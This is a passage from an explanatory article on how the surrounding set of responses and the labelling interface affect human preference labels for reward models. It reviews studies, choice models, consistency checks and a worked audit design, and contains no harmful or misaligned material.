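The study didn't vary the other paintings in a session, so it offers no direct evidence about set effects. In principle, the method should protect the paintings' ranking from shifts in the rating scale, but a shift in the ratings that fix the scale would still move every final score. Comparisons also remain vulnerable to decoys and to features that stand out only in pairs. The full design was expensive, with 45,900 comparisons and 3,750 ratings. NVIDIA used both kinds of label more cheaply by training a reward model on ratings and then on comparisons,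 which slightly improved the model.

### Changing the question, the training or the display

An interface can also influence how people judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simple delivery game in which a vehicle scores points by reaching its goal efficiently. People learned the rules, watched pairs of short paths and chose one path from each pair. An algorithm then tried to infer how the game awards points from the choices alone.

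To do this, the algorithm has to assume what people base their choices on. They might prefer the path that earns more points, or the one with better decisions. For example, winning a lottery earns more than losing, but buying the ticket may have been a bad decision either way.

The team ran three studies, each with a control group. In one, the screen showed each path's points or a measure of how far its decisions fell short of the best possible play. In another, people learned to calculate one of these two measures. The third changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about immediate outcomes or one about decision-making.

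| What changed | Basis encouraged | People (changed group, control) | Choices moved towards it | Learned reward improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Points | 39, 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Display | Decisions | 43, 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Points | 10, 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Training | Decisions | 10, 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Question | Points | 9, 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Question | Decisions | 9, 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

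In a follow-up, people trained in one game and then made choices in another. Training on points still moved their choices, but training on decisions didn't, perhaps because the calculation was tiring. The learned reward improved with both kinds of training. Another follow-up tested two new questions in a game involving chance. Neither significantly moved choices towards its intended basis, and only one clearly improved the learned reward.

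The results for the learned reward are less certain than those for choices, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged them by comparing curves and most groups had only nine or ten people. The two outcomes also did not always change together. Training on points changed choices as intended but made the reward worse, while training on decisions in a different game improved the reward without measurably changing choices.

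The display study is the hardest to copy because it needs the scores that the algorithm is supposed to learn. Changing the question raters are asked takes almost no extra work. To reduce set effects, a labelling screen could ask how satisfied the rater would be if this were the only answer they received. Training could also show raters the same response alongside weaker responses and then alongside stronger ones. There is no evidence yet for either idea, because these studies never varied which paths appeared together.

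### When this corrects raters and when it steers them

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. This distinction is clear in a game whose scoring everyone has learned. It is less clear for AI responses, where people often form a preference only when asked for one. Asking which answer is safer may produce a different preference from asking which is more helpful, and neither is simply a more accurate measurement of the other.

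A better fit between labels and the training formula doesn't show that raters have improved. If every rater always chose the longer response, their choices would satisfy IIA perfectly, because the other responses on the screen would never affect which of two they preferred. The reward model would learn only to prefer longer responses.

An intervention corrects raters if it moves their labels towards a standard that the developer didn't build into the intervention. For example, if a developer plants factual errors in some responses, and a new question leads raters to catch more of them without telling raters about the errors, the question has probably improved their labels. Other possible standards are whether a program passes its tests, or what the same rater decides after an hour of checking sources.

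Matters of taste may have no correct answer to check the labels against. The developer could show raters the choices they made under both versions of the interface and ask which they stand by. If the raters have no clear answer, the developer is choosing what the assistant will value by choosing which question to ask, and should publish that question with the data.

### Recording the set and modelling it

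For every label, a developer can store the other responses on the screen, their positions, the order of the screens and an anonymous code for the rater. Keeping these records takes little effort. It doesn't remove set effects, but nobody can measure or correct them after labeling without the records. Draws, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, offer 12 items that help developers check a task for biases such as anchoring and describe them to later users of the data. They found that studies using online workers rarely considered such biases.

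With the sets on record, a developer can use a choice model that takes them into account. In the standard formula, each option has one score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, let the score change with the other options in the set $S$:

$$u_A(S) = v_A + \sum_{k} v_A(k) + \sum_{k,\,l} v_A(k, l) + \dots \qquad P(A \mid S) = \frac{e^{u_A(S)}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{u_j(S)}}$$

Here $v_A$ is A's own score, $v_A(k)$ is the change when option $k$ is present, and $v_A(k,l)$ is the extra change when $k$ and $l$ are present together. $v_A(k)$ is positive when $k$ is a decoy that helps A, and negative when $k$ is a near-duplicate that takes votes from A. The team's neural network estimates these terms from the options' features, and the developer can limit how many options interact at once.

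In an invented example, Coke and 7-Up each get half the choices when they are the only two options. Adding Pepsi cuts Coke's share to 1% and leaves 7-Up's at 50%, because nearly all cola drinkers prefer Pepsi. DeepHalo recovered this pattern from simulated choices, but a model with one score per drink can't reproduce it.

On real data the gains were smaller. For Londoners choosing how to travel, DeepHalo assigned a typical probability of 53% to the option people chose, compared with 51% for the best flexible model that ignored the set and 42% for the standard formula. Most of the improvement over the standard formula therefore came from flexibility rather than from including the set. For hotel bookings from lists of up to 38 hotels, DeepHalo reached 8.0%, compared with 7.6% for the best model that ignored the set.

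A reward model needs a score for a response on its own, and this is harder to extract. When people choose between A and B, the data reveal only the total difference:

$$u_A - u_B = (v_A - v_B) + \big(v_A(B) - v_B(A)\big)$$

When people choose response A over response B, A might be better, or B might make it look better. Pairwise comparisons alone can't distinguish these explanations, however many people choose. Larger sets can reveal how a third response changes the gap between A and B, but the developer still has to decide which set counts as neutral. DeepHalo hasn't been tested on AI responses, and it would need data in which similar responses appear in many different sets.

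Developers can also vote over reordered batches when a model supplies the labels, or give near-duplicates less weight during training.

### Consistency checks

Another option is to remove unreliable labels. Ghafouri and colleagues tried this on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict (harmful or not) for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half also rated prompts 13 points higher on average.

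This figure is based on how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, not on whether they changed their minds. The team divided that variance by the variance expected from a random selection of the same person's ratings. An annotator who rated one self-harm prompt 20 and another 90 would look inconsistent even if the second was far worse. Someone who rated both near 100 would look consistent, which may help explain why the "consistent" annotators gave higher ratings.

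In simulations with samples of five annotators, the verdict flipped for 17 prompts when the samples came only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Because restricting the pool to either half changed some verdicts, the flips alone don't show that filtering made the labels more accurate. Filtering can also remove people with unusual but stable views.

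Repeated items are a better check for set effects. In the PRISM dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person rated identical responses at least 15 points apart. One person rated the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. The team took this inconsistency as a sign that the person had no real preference. A set effect could also explain it, because PRISM's participants often rated several responses on one screen, and a plain greeting may look poor beside a warm one. The dataset includes the full sets, so researchers could test this explanation.

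For routine use, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 project. The repeats can be used to estimate how noisy the labels are. Estimating how much of that noise comes from the set also requires showing some repeated items in the same set and others in a different one.

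### An audit with numbers

Suppose raters rank four responses per screen, and a developer wants to know whether the way they order two of them, A and B, depends on the other two. The developer picks 300 pairs and assigns six raters to each, choosing the other two responses at random for each rater. Every rater ranks the pair in two separate sessions. In the second session, three of the six see the same four responses again, and the other three see A and B with two new ones. The interface shuffles the positions every time.

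Some raters will reverse A and B even when the set is unchanged, through noise or a change of position. Their reversal rate $p_0$ is the baseline. If the rate with new neighbours, $p_1$, is higher, the difference is due to membership. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\big]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

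repeated judgements. With a baseline of 15% and a rise of 5 points,

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.1275 + 0.16)}{0.0025} \approx 903$$

Having three raters judge each of 300 pairs gives 900 repeated judgements per group, which is close enough. Each repeated judgement takes two screens, so the audit needs about 3,600 screens across the two groups.

| Reversals, same set | Reversals, new neighbours | Repeated judgements per group | Screens in total |
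|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 683 | 2,732 |
| 15% | 20% | 903 | 3,612 |
| 20% | 25% | 1,091 | 4,364 |
| 30% | 35% | 1,374 | 5,496 |

The 15% baseline is a guess. It is set below the 19% of cases in which Dsouza and Kovatchev's students picked opposite winners, because one person repeating a judgement should be somewhat more consistent than two different people. A small pilot would give a better figure. The formula treats the judgements as independent, so each rater should contribute to both groups, and the analysis should allow for some raters and pairs having unusually many reversals.

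Memory is the main threat to this design. People may recognise an unchanged screen more easily than a changed one and repeat their old answer, which would make the set effect look larger than it is. Leaving a week between sessions would help. Using different people for the two judgements would avoid the problem but raise the baseline and therefore the cost.

The audit can detect only fairly large effects. Under the same assumptions as the earlier calculation for batches, a rise in reversals from 15% to 20% means the neighbours account for about 8% of the variance in how raters see the difference between A and B. If they accounted for 1%, reversals would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, and detecting that rise would take more than 40,000 repeated judgements in each group.

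Counting reversals also doesn't show the direction of the effect, which matters more for training. To test for a particular bias, the developer can show one group of labelers A and B with a flawed copy of A, and another group A and B with an unrelated response. Detecting a rise in A's share of the choices between A and B from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560 such choices per group, and no labeler has to judge the same responses twice.

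| Remedy | What it reduces | What it leaves | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response at a time | Effects of neighbours on the screen | Effects of the session | Raters miss faults that a comparison would expose | Good for model judges checking explicit rules, limited for people |
| More rating categories | Some of the shift in ratings | Large shifts even with 100 categories | Almost none | Good for simple stimuli |
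| Described scale points | Possibly reliance on neighbours | Different uses of the scale | Writing and testing descriptions | Weak for set effects |
| Reference items | Differences in range between sets | Differences in rank and between groups of raters | More to read, and good and bad answers to write | Mixed, from audio |
| Shared calibration set | Differences in strictness, without adding batch differences | Set effects in later items | 3% to 11% of the work in two translation tests | Good for scale use, none for set effects |
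| Side-by-side display | Inconsistent marking of shared faults | Exaggerated differences in style | 20% more time when marking errors, 60% less when only choosing | Good for consistency, weak for set effects |
| Ratings plus comparisons | Dependence of the order on the rating scale | Decoys, and shifts in the ratings that fix the scale | Two kinds of label | Good for agreement, none for set effects |
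| New question or training | Mismatch between raters and the formula | Possible steering | Low for a question, higher for training | Small studies of simple games |
| Recording the set | Nothing directly | All set effects | Very low | Not needed, since it only preserves information |
| Choice model that includes the set | Errors from assuming IIA | Doubt about a response's score on its own | Varied sets and a more complex model | Good for travel and hotels, none for AI responses |
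| Consistency checks | Some unreliable labels | Biases that people repeat consistently | About 5% more labels for simple repeats | Good for finding noise, weak for filtering |
| Audit with changed and unchanged sets | Nothing directly | Effects too small to detect | About 3,600 screens for a 5-point rise | Statistical calculation only |
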